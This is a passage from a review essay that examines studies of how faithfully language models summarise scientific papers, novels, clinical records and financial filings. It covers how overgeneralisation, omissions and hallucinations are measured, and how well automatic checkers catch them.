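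This test was not blind. The writers knew which briefs were theirs, and they were assessing a program that people thought might replace writers like them. They had also chosen some of the papers because they were full of jargon or controversial, and they gave ChatGPT basic instructions, so the scores are weak evidence of how far behind the model was. The complaint about missing context is more convincing, partly because the headache specialists, who rated unlabelled answers, also valued interpretation over listing.

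Comparisons of very short summaries depend heavily on whose summary represents human work. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected more than 35,000 notes, usually one sentence long, that researchers had written about papers in their reference lists. They had five freely downloadable models summarise the papers' abstracts, and gave them the length of each researcher's note as a guide. Four of the five models averaged 43 to 153 words, against the researchers' 25. Lyu and Ke compared the summaries using formulas that count things like shared words and sentence length, without human raters. By one formula, a reader would need about 15 years of schooling for the researchers' notes and 18 to 24 for the models' summaries. The researchers also used more words that weren't in the abstract (46 per cent, compared with 33 to 40 per cent for the models), but they may have read the whole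 paper.

Some papers had notes from more than one researcher, so Lyu and Ke could compare the researchers' notes with each other. On a common measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two researchers' notes on the same paper scored 0.27. Summaries by Gemma 3, one of the smaller models, scored 0.26 against a researcher's note. A model's summary can therefore differ from one person's about as much as another person's would, so the difference alone doesn't mean that the model chose the wrong points.

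### Raters and very long texts

To score informativeness, a rater has to know what is in the source text. It is realistic to expect this for a news story but doubtful for a novel. Liu and colleagues mention in their instructions for the Chinese novels that a text may exceed 100,000 characters. Reading that many at 300 characters a minute would take more than five and a half hours, not counting the six summaries.

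The crowd workers who wrote new summaries had two hours for each text. Anyone given a novel of that length must have skimmed it, yet raters found the new synopses more informative than the models'. Perhaps the 24 novels in this part of the study were shorter, or perhaps a skilled skimmer can write a good synopsis. More worryingly, the raters may have skimmed too and been unable to tell what was missing.

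The raters did agree closely about how informative the summaries of the novels were. Their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect, the highest for any quality in any of the five collections. But they could still have been wrong. If they had all judged a synopsis by how much plot it contained, for example, they would have agreed without knowing whether it contained the right plot.

The result for scientific papers is more reassuring, because judge models can process a whole paper. Human summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 for the longest third. The models' lead in coherence also disappeared as the papers got longer. This suggests that models summarise long texts less well than people do, although the judges may also have had trouble with the middle of a long paper. Another solution is to find raters who already know the text, such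 as fiction writers rating summaries of their own stories.

### How old the models were

Most of these results come from models that few people would choose today. The press writers used GPT-4-era models, and the headache specialists rated answers from early 2025. The five models in Liu and colleagues' study were current between March and May 2026, but developers have released stronger ones since. A better model could close a human lead of half a point or less on a five-point scale, so the gap may already be smaller than in these studies.

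GPT-4's summaries beat human ones in 2023, but those of much stronger models lost to human ones in 2026. Models did not get worse at summarising in those three years, so the studies' results do not track how models have changed. The results more likely differ because the later study had better human summaries and made its raters consider content before choosing a favourite. If a new model wins a blind comparison, it is worth checking who wrote the human summaries, and for what purpose, before concluding that the model summarises better than people do.

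## Overstated conclusions in summaries of scientific papers

Ratings of overall quality do not show how often summaries overgeneralise, so researchers have to apply the same coding rules to each summary and its source text and check whether the wording has changed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did this for 4,900 summaries by ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*.

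The source texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many fields, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The articles all reported clinical studies. Peters and Chin-Yee started in January 2024 with four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and added six newer ones in March 2025, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two specialists coded every text. A third researcher coded 100 of them without knowing which came from models, and agreed closely with the other two.

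### Three signs of a broad conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee classed a text as broad if its statements about results had at least one of three features. The first is what linguists call a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word such as "many" to show how much of the category it covers, as in "Parental warmth is protective." The second is the present tense for a past result. "The drug worked" describes the patients in the study, while "the drug works" suggests that it will help other people too. The third is recommending an action instead of describing a result. A study can find that a treatment helped without showing that doctors should prescribe it.

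| Feature | Finding in the abstract | Wording in the AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| No quantity | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for them (Llama 3.3) |
| Present tense | Caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats (ChatGPT-3.5) |
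| Advice | The findings have immediate implications for government communicators | Government communicators should consider more formal designs (Claude 2) |

Under these rules, "Naps reduce errors among shift workers" would count as broad, but "Naps reduced errors among 31 nurses" would not, even though the nurses' study could not show that naps caused the reduction. A summary can therefore exaggerate a finding without being counted as broad.

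The three features also overlap. A generic is in the present tense by definition, and advice nearly always is, so a text with any of the features will almost always state a result in the present tense. The published counts for the four older models are consistent with this. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that switched from the past tense to the present (for example, 41 and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo with the simplest prompt). In practice, the overall score seems to count changes of tense.

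### The 73 per cent figure

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to summarise all 100 without introducing inaccuracies, and 93 of its summaries had broad conclusions. The 73 per cent that appeared in headlines is the difference between 93 and 20.

This is the number of summaries that broadened a conclusion minus the number that narrowed one, so it can hide errors in both directions. For example, Claude 2 broadened 10 of the full set of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, but the published table gives its overgeneralisations as zero. Llama 3.3 narrowed none with the accuracy prompt, so 73 is also the number it broadened. The coding can't record further broadening in the 20 abstracts that were already broad, so Llama 3.3 broadened 73 of the 80 conclusions it could have, or 91 per cent.

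That is the worst result in the study, and it came from one model with one prompt. With the same prompt and the same abstracts, the net figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4 per cent. A broader conclusion is also not necessarily wrong, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the conclusions were true. Peters's university, Utrecht, nevertheless wrote in its press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that chatbots produce inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 per cent of cases. In *AI Chatbots Are Becoming Even Worse At Summarizing Data*, Wilkins wrote that as many as 73 per cent of chatbots' "seemingly reliable answers" could be inaccurate, although the study tested only summaries of scientific texts.

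The choice of journals also affects the results. Across all 200 abstracts, 108 had broad conclusions, which means that 88 of the 100 from the general science journals did, leaving only 12 for a model to broaden. Top medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, so a model can broaden far more of their abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models on medical abstracts only. A chatbot summarising abstracts from *Nature* would probably produce fewer overgeneralisations by this measure, because the scientists had already written broad conclusions.

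### Differences between models

The results varied widely between models. These are the net percentages for the 100 medical abstracts with three prompts: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request to avoid inaccuracies. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
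| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 2 | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

With the plain prompt, Claude models scored lowest in both the older and the newer group. Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more. Scores rose with each release within the Llama and Claude families. But ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both scored lower with the plain prompt than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so the trend depends heavily on ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The trend is weak evidence about models released since.

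*NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest written by medical experts for other doctors, had covered all 100 full articles, so the models' summaries could be compared with human ones. The digests were not significantly more likely than the articles to have broad conclusions, but the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these three models' summaries as in the digests.

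The 4.85 is an odds ratio, so its usual paraphrase, "nearly five times as likely", can exaggerate the gap. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. The medical abstracts had 20 broad conclusions and 80 restricted ones, so their odds were 0.25. Llama 3.3's summaries had 93 and 7, so their odds were 13.3. The odds ratio is about 53, although the share of broad conclusions rose less than fivefold. Similarly, if 40 per cent of the digests had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 per cent of the AI summaries did, which is just under twice the share.

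The odds ratio of 4.85 is also an average of very different results. The published coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Claude, which did best on the abstracts, was not part of the comparison.

### Whether a broader conclusion is an error

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepted that the models relaxed the wording of abstracts but questioned whether this was a fault. A broader phrase can still be accurate, and may go no further than what most readers would reasonably infer from the study. Scientists routinely generalise in their discussion sections, and people read summaries to make sense of findings, which takes some interpretation. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely models keep to a cautious kind of text, and their coding cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary inference.

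Their own examples support the last point. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" in the coffee summary is unlikely to mislead anyone. But another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns a correlation into a causal claim, which matters far more than a change of tense, yet Peters and Chin-Yee list both as the same kind of change.

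Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledged that broad conclusions are sometimes justified and useful, and said they were not judging whether those in the summaries were. They compared the summaries with the source text because someone who asks only for a summary is asking what the text says, and because its authors may have avoided a broader conclusion for lack of evidence. Peters later told Live Science that generalising can seem harmless until one realises that it has changed the meaning (*AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*). The grading rules in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) go further and count a summary as faithful only if it keeps the strength of the document's main claim, even when the claim is false.

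This reply succeeds if the question is whether a summary is faithful, because a reader who wants to know what the researchers concluded should not get a stronger conclusion, even a plausible one. Grawitch is right, though, that the coding doesn't show how often summaries leave people with false beliefs about medicine.

There is less support for Grawitch's description of abstracts as the cautious part of a paper. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly about 14,000 articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, not the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The ratings came from a single model and measure how strongly claims are stated, not how broadly,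 but they do not suggest that summaries are overstated only in comparison with unusually cautious abstracts.

Some abstracts exaggerate, and a faithful summary of one will exaggerate too. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts that were worded to favour a cancer treatment, although the trials had found no significant benefit on their main measure. Other researchers had already rewritten each abstract in neutral language. Yun and colleagues had 22 models put both versions into plain language, then had three judge models rate how beneficial the treatment seemed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the judges' average ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for summaries of the exaggerated versions. A summary that toned down the exaggeration would have served patients better, but it would have been less faithful to its source.

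### How readers interpret broad wording

Grawitch's objection would be stronger if readers took broad and restricted wording to mean the same thing. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". The participants, 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or medicine, rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.

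Across all the groups, conclusions in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower for breadth than generics, and hedged ones scored 0.30 points lower, so the wording has a small effect on how people read a finding. The effect was smaller for laypeople than for specialists. When a conclusion was changed from a generic to the past tense, psychologists' ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's. Laypeople treated past-tense findings as applying almost as widely as generics.

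For a lay reader, then, the switch of tense that dominates the 2025 scores may do little harm by itself, which partly supports Grawitch. Specialists notice the difference and use it, so they lose information when a summary erases it. The results don't show whether either group came to believe anything false. Participants saw isolated sentences, and a high rating could mean only that they recognised how broad the sentence was.

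ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6 per cent of people chose the generic and 64 per cent chose "this study suggests", while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52 per cent of its answers, often on the grounds that it was clear and confident. This preference might help explain why generics are so common in AI summaries, but a model's survey answers are a poor guide to how it writes. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", yet an earlier version had written broad conclusions in 87 of 100 summaries when given the accuracy prompt.

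### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding with the models of 2026. Grawitch tried their three prompts on their own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledged that this check was only anecdotal.

The closest larger test measures how certain claims sound, not how broadly they apply. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models reword single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, then used a judge model to rate whether each new version sounded more or less certain. One rewording described a heart that "appears" to be at the upper end of normal size as "a normal size". When asked to rewrite scientific findings as newspaper reports, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 46 per cent and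 Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70 per cent. Gemini mostly made the findings sound more certain, whereas GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in about 31 per cent of cases and raised it in 15 per cent.

Belem and colleagues also tested five mostly smaller models on whole abstracts, with tasks that included summarising. The models raised the certainty of 11 to 23 per cent of the claims and lowered it for only 2 to 4 per cent. This suggests that the tendency to overstate has continued beyond the models of 2025, but certainty is hard to measure. People who judged the same pairs of sentences had an agreement score of only about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The model used to judge certainty matched the average human opinion better than a typical person did, but Belem and colleagues checked this only for single sentences.

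Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation of Claude for summarising science may be out of date. Of the five models tested on whole abstracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most lopsided errors, raising a claim's certainty about 11 times as often as it lowered it.

### Prompts and temperature as remedies

In the 2025 study, asking for accuracy made overgeneralisation worse in five of the six models tested with that prompt. DeepSeek's net score rose from 26 to 67 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Live Science reported that the prompt made chatbots twice as likely to overgeneralise, but the figure is another odds ratio (1.90). Averaged over the six models, the share of medical summaries with broad conclusions rose from about 53 to 64 per cent.

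Peters and Chin-Yee suggested, but had not tested, that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. Length might also explain the result. One present-tense finding is enough for a summary to count as broad, so if the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, they had more chances to include one.

Belem and colleagues found that telling models to keep the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced changes of certainty in both directions, but overstatement remained more common than understatement. When the models were also told explicitly to preserve certainty, the two became roughly equally common. With all three instructions, 42 per cent of news-style rewrites still changed the certainty, down from 64 per cent.

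Another possible remedy is lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give the others more of a chance. Suppose that after "the treatment", a model gives "is" a 60 per cent chance and "was" 40 per cent at temperature 1. To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. At 0.7, "is" has a 64 per cent chance, and at 0 it is certain. Temperature 0 would make "was" certain instead if the model had rated it more likely.

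A low temperature thus makes a model's summaries more consistent without making them more careful, which may be why the two studies disagree about its effect. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found 9 to 20 per cent more changes of certainty at 0 than at 1, most of them towards greater certainty. Many chatbot apps don't let users adjust the temperature.

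Peters and Chin-Yee also proposed that developers instruct their models to report results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, which depends heavily on tense. Lay readers might still overgeneralise, given how broadly they interpreted past-tense findings in the 2026 study. A user could instead ask how many people took part, who they were and what the researchers could not rule out. A similar request, for caveats and comparisons, made the summaries of company filings less misleading.

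## Checking summaries of books, records and reports claim by claim

Overgeneralisation is only one way for a summary to depart from its source text. To measure faithfulness as a whole, researchers split a summary into single claims, look for support for each claim in the source text, and calculate a score:

*faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary*

A summary scores 90 per cent if 18 of its 20 claims are supported. The score depends partly on how the researchers split sentences into claims. Suppose a summary of a hospital record reads "She had pneumonia and took antibiotics for ten days", but she took them for only seven. The sentence scores 50 per cent if it is split into two claims (she had pneumonia; she took antibiotics for ten days), and 67 per cent if "she took antibiotics" and "for ten days" count separately. Every claim also has the same weight, so a summary can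 contain a dangerous error and still score well if enough of its other claims are supported.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as support. The marking instructions in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a test of how well models understand whole books, count any reasonable inference from the text as support. A stricter rule would give lower scores. Most claim-by-claim studies count true information from outside the source text as an error.

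### Why omissions need a separate measure

As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out, a summary can have full support and still leave out a decision or condition that the reader needs. Coverage measures this against an agreed list of important points:

*coverage = listed points in the summary ÷ all listed points*

Take an invented hospital record:

> A 58-year-old woman came in with a cough and a fever. She had pneumonia and took antibiotics for seven days. Penicillin gave her a rash, so we changed the drug. Her kidney test was slightly abnormal and needs repeating within a week. A scan showed a small spot on one lung, and she should have another scan in three months.

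The summary reads: "A 58-year-old woman came to hospital with a cough and a fever. She had pneumonia and took antibiotics for seven days." It contains six claims (a woman of 58 came to hospital, she had a cough, she had a fever, she had pneumonia, she took antibiotics, she took them for seven days). The record supports all six, so the summary's faithfulness is 100 per cent.

Now suppose her doctors agree that a summary should include five points: the pneumonia, the antibiotics, the reaction to penicillin, the repeat kidney test and the repeat scan. The summary includes two of the five, so its coverage is 40 per cent. It leaves out the reaction and the repeat scan, so a doctor relying on it could prescribe penicillin and would not know to scan her lung again.

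Agreeing on the list is difficult. Specialists can disagree even on the narrower question of whether a summary already includes a given sentence. For *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had two hospital doctors decide whether each of 300 sentences from patients' notes appeared in a summary fully, indirectly or not at all. Their agreement score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Doctors would probably agree less on which sentences should appear.

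### Novels

Checking a summary of a novel takes someone who knows the whole book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 novels for pleasure. Five models summarised each novel. If a book was too long for a model to process at once, the model summarised it in chunks and merged the results. The novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned about them in training. GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted passages from the book as evidence. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

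The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and Kim and colleagues counted how many of these comments complained of omissions.

| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims marked faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

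Claude's summaries averaged about 23 claims, so even the best model made roughly two claims per summary that the book did not fully support. Only five of the 130 summaries had no such claims. Claude's lead depends heavily on how one counts partly supported claims. If they count as faithful, Claude scores 98 per cent and GPT-4 scores 94. Claude also received much larger chunks than GPT-4, often the whole book, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

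GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote equally faithful summaries, but readers complained more often about omissions in GPT-4 Turbo's. A comparison of faithfulness alone would not show this difference.

Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or the state of a character or relationship. One summary said a character's father pressured him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job. Readers had to reason from several parts of the story to reject about half of the unfaithful claims, because no single sentence contradicted them.

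Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into characters, events, details, relationships and themes. Readers complained of missing events in 33 to 65 per cent of summaries, depending on the model. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book. Most of the other models also had trouble with the pages after the story, and mixed up names from those pages with the characters. The readers had no list of points that every summary should include, and reported only the omissions they happened to notice. The omission figures therefore do not measure coverage, and a summary that drew no complaint may still be incomplete.

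All five models are now obsolete. *LongNovel* (2026) is a more recent test with extracts of up to about 100,000 tokens, but it measures how well models detect errors in summaries, not how often they make them. Its 600 test summaries cover Chinese novels and chapters of English books. Half contain errors, which fall into eight types, such as wrong numbers, reversed causes and invented events. The models tested include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper describes the task as still challenging. Some of the errors were planted by models told to add them to a human-written summary, and these may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes by accident.

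### Clinical trial records

A short, structured document should be easier to summarise faithfully. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested this with 200 records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials. Most were cancer trials, and the rest were on mental health or type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every record, one each for doctors, patients and health insurers, giving 1,800 in all. Williams instructed the models to use only the record and to flag missing information.

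One person then compared 51 of the summaries with their records and scored them from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six qualities. The lowest average was 1.55, for avoiding unsupported claims. Accuracy of facts and figures averaged 2.29, and handling of statistics 2.73. The models therefore usually reported statistics properly but often added claims that were not in the record, even though the prompt forbade it. An added claim, such as an explanation of how a drug works, may still be true.

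The score for balance between good and bad results was 2.71, which Williams took as a sign that the models tended to favour good news. That reading is strained, because the score is so close to full marks. The study's main weakness is that it used only one rater. Deciding whether a claim is unsupported is partly a matter of judgement, and nobody checked whether a second person would have agreed. The scores also can't easily be converted into the share of claims that were wrong.

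### Consultation notes and hospital records

Published error rates for medical summaries vary widely depending on whether researchers count sentences or whole summaries. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written consultation notes from 18 different set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and an omission rate of 3.45 per cent, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, and omissions in 47 per cent.

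The two results are closer than they look, because the first study counted sentences and the second counted summaries. If each sentence has a 1.47 per cent chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, a 30-sentence note has a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). At that rate, a doctor who reads 20 such notes a day would see about seven that contain a hallucination.

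The two studies differ on how dangerous the errors were. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44 per cent of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. In the emergency summaries, the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors could cause permanent harm or worse. Both results have limits, because at least one of the researchers who studied the consultation notes works for Tortus AI, which develops AI tools for clinicians, and the emergency summaries came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hospitals would no longer choose.

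Hospitals now also have summarising tools inside their record systems, and doctors can rate the results as they work. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected feedback on 208 such summaries, which was positive for 133. Doctors wrote comments on 147 of the summaries, and Lin and colleagues report that these comments mentioned 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. This suggests that omissions are the bigger problem, but doctors comment only on errors they notice. A doctor who knows the patient will quickly notice a missing diagnosis, but may mistake an invented detail for something a colleague recorded.

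Bodanki, Capone and colleagues report much less favourable results in a 2026 preprint evaluating a tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a post by a digital health company, an automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79 per cent of them as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

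Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight clinical facts is too strong, because no doctor checked most of the flagged claims. Bodanki and colleagues developed the detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, which contained 295 claims. It agreed with doctors on 96.95 per cent of these claims and disagreed on nine. At the same error rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7 per cent if every error were a false alarm, or about 14.8 per cent if every error were a missed hallucination. Five summaries are too few to show that this error rate holds for the other 671.

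The finding on omissions may be more important. The tool used an average of only 5.8 per cent of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so the notes it used may also have contained many of the facts in the others. However, the summary will miss any fact that appears only in an unused note, and the reader cannot tell which notes the tool used. When the tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 38 per cent of 385 pairs, though notes added in the meantime might explain some of the changes.

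### Financial documents

Besides checking a summary against a list of important points, researchers can measure omissions by testing whether a reader of the summary would make the same decision as a reader of the source text. Lee and colleagues, whose work on caveats is discussed above, ran this test on 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large US companies. Four models wrote the summaries. Two others, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged from either the full text or a summary whether the company's prospects were good, bad or neutral.

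A model can reach a different decision when it reads the same text again, so Lee and colleagues also had the deciding models reread the full text. This changed 7 per cent of decisions on the filings, compared with the 31.5 per cent mentioned earlier for summaries by GPT-5.4 mini with a basic prompt. Most of the changes therefore came from summarising. The deciding models also reached different conclusions about a quarter of the time when given summaries of the same document by two different models.

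The main cause seems to have been missing context. Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts and found that 25 per cent of these facts were caveats, comparisons or other qualifications, compared with 9 per cent in the summaries. For instance, a summary might report that profits rose but leave out that the rise came from selling a building.

To test this explanation, the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a decision. The original decision returned in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts from the filing restored it in only 16 to 19 per cent, so the extra length alone can't account for the improvement. But most of the original decisions did not return, so other differences between the summaries and the filings must have played a part.

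No human investors took part in the experiment. An experienced analyst might notice that a summary lacked a comparison with last year and look it up, or might ignore the caveats even when reading the full filing. The experiment also uses the decision made from the full text as the correct one, although a summary could remove a distraction and lead to a better decision.

### What automatic checkers catch and miss

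Human checking is too slow and expensive for everyday use. Kim and colleagues paid about $40 per summary, so they tested whether a model could check claims instead. The test used 723 claims about seven of the novels, 69 of which their readers had marked as unfaithful. A checker that passed every claim would be right 90 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a checker works.

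Kim and colleagues therefore used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the checker finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its context window, scored 0.96 for recognising faithful claims and 0.58 for unfaithful ones. A checker that found 40 of the 69 errors and raised 29 false alarms would get the same score for unfaithful claims. Claude 3 Opus missed all the unfaithful claims in Claude's own summaries, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

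The checker did worse when given less of the book. When GPT-4 Turbo checked each claim against only the five most relevant passages, found by a software search, the score for unfaithful claims was 0.25. Searching works for claims that a single passage can settle, such as a date or a name, but fails for claims such as "the narrative is non-linear", which require knowledge of the whole book.

Williams used a much smaller kind of checker on the trial summaries. It estimates how likely a record is to imply a given sentence and how likely it is to contradict it. The support estimate correlated weakly with the human rater's overall scores (0.30). Its correlation with unsupported claims, the most serious fault, was effectively zero (−0.06).

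Williams suggested that the checker passes plausible additions because they do not contradict the record. This explanation is incomplete, because the checker scores contradiction separately, and a sentence that the record neither supports nor contradicts should get a low score for support. The checker may have been too weak for the task. It gave sentences an average support score of only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on the model that wrote them, which leaves little room to distinguish good sentences from bad ones. Summaries with higher contradiction scores also tended to get better marks from the human rater for balanced reporting. Unless one of the scales was reversed, a working checker would produce the opposite result.

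A test by the research organisation RAND also gives reason for caution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked several AI systems to sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The systems were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 17 per cent of the time if the six categories were equally common. The systems did not write any summaries, so these results do not show how often AI summaries are wrong. The scoring was also harsh, since a system would get no credit for calling a partly inaccurate claim unsupported, even though it had noticed a problem.

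Automatic checkers are most useful for errors that one passage can disprove. They are less reliable for plausible additions and for claims about a whole document. Most models in these tests were weaker than those available now. A current model would probably find more of the errors in the summaries of novels, but it may still miss some, because finding the hardest ones requires the understanding of the text that the summarising model lacked.

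### Finding omissions automatically

An omission detector must first estimate which information in the source is important. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on notes from 5,000 hospital stays and the summaries doctors had written of them, so that it learned which kinds of sentence the doctors tended to include. For a new patient, it ranks every sentence in the notes and has a language model check whether the AI summary includes the top 100. Any that are missing go to a doctor as possible omissions. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary.

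Lin and colleagues tested the detector, which had learned from doctors' past choices, against a language model asked to rank sentences by importance. They used 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two doctors reviewed each method's ten strongest suggestions for each summary, without knowing which method had produced them. On average, at least one of the doctors confirmed 5.6 of the detector's ten suggestions as important omissions, compared with 3.3 of the language model's.

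The figure of 5.6 covers only omissions found among the ten suggestions the doctors saw. Two of the suggestions could also concern the same fact, since the detector works with sentences. Each suggestion came with a short AI-written explanation of its place in the patient's history, which might have made it seem more important. More fundamentally, the detector learns the habits of the doctors who wrote the earlier summaries. If they regularly forgot to mention repeat scans, it would learn to treat them as unimportant.

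Simpler detectors avoid this problem by not judging importance. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) used lightweight software to turn passages into numbers that represent their meaning, then flagged parts of the source text that resembled nothing in the summary. They tested the method on expert-validated French medical texts and described its performance as satisfactory compared with methods that rely on GPT. Lin and colleagues objected that such a detector does not consider clinical importance. It could flag a patient's remark about the hospital car park as readily as an allergy.

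Karkehabadi and colleagues tried a different approach, for readers who already know which fact matters. In the invented hospital record, their detector would replace "penicillin" with the name of another drug and leave the summary unchanged. A language model would then calculate how likely the summary's wording is, given each version of the record. The wording should be much less likely given the altered record if the summary mentions the reaction to penicillin, but the change should make little difference if the summary omits it. In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair included the fact, four models gave a useful signal. But the result also depended on how the summary phrased the fact, so it can't serve as a probability that the fact is there.

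### Whether a second checking pass helps

Checkers can find some errors, but there is only modest evidence that having a model check and correct its own summary helps. Lee and colleagues had a model choose between two summaries by checking them against the source text. The share of changed decisions was lower than with a random choice, by 2.0 percentage points for the filings and 3.7 points for the calls. Only the difference for the calls was statistically significant.

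They had also let the checking model edit the summaries, but in early trials its edits tended to make the summaries worse by breaking up the context they had preserved. Correcting a summary means rewriting it again, with the same risks as the first rewrite. A commercial forecasting product that used the method therefore went back to the full document whenever the check could not resolve a disagreement.

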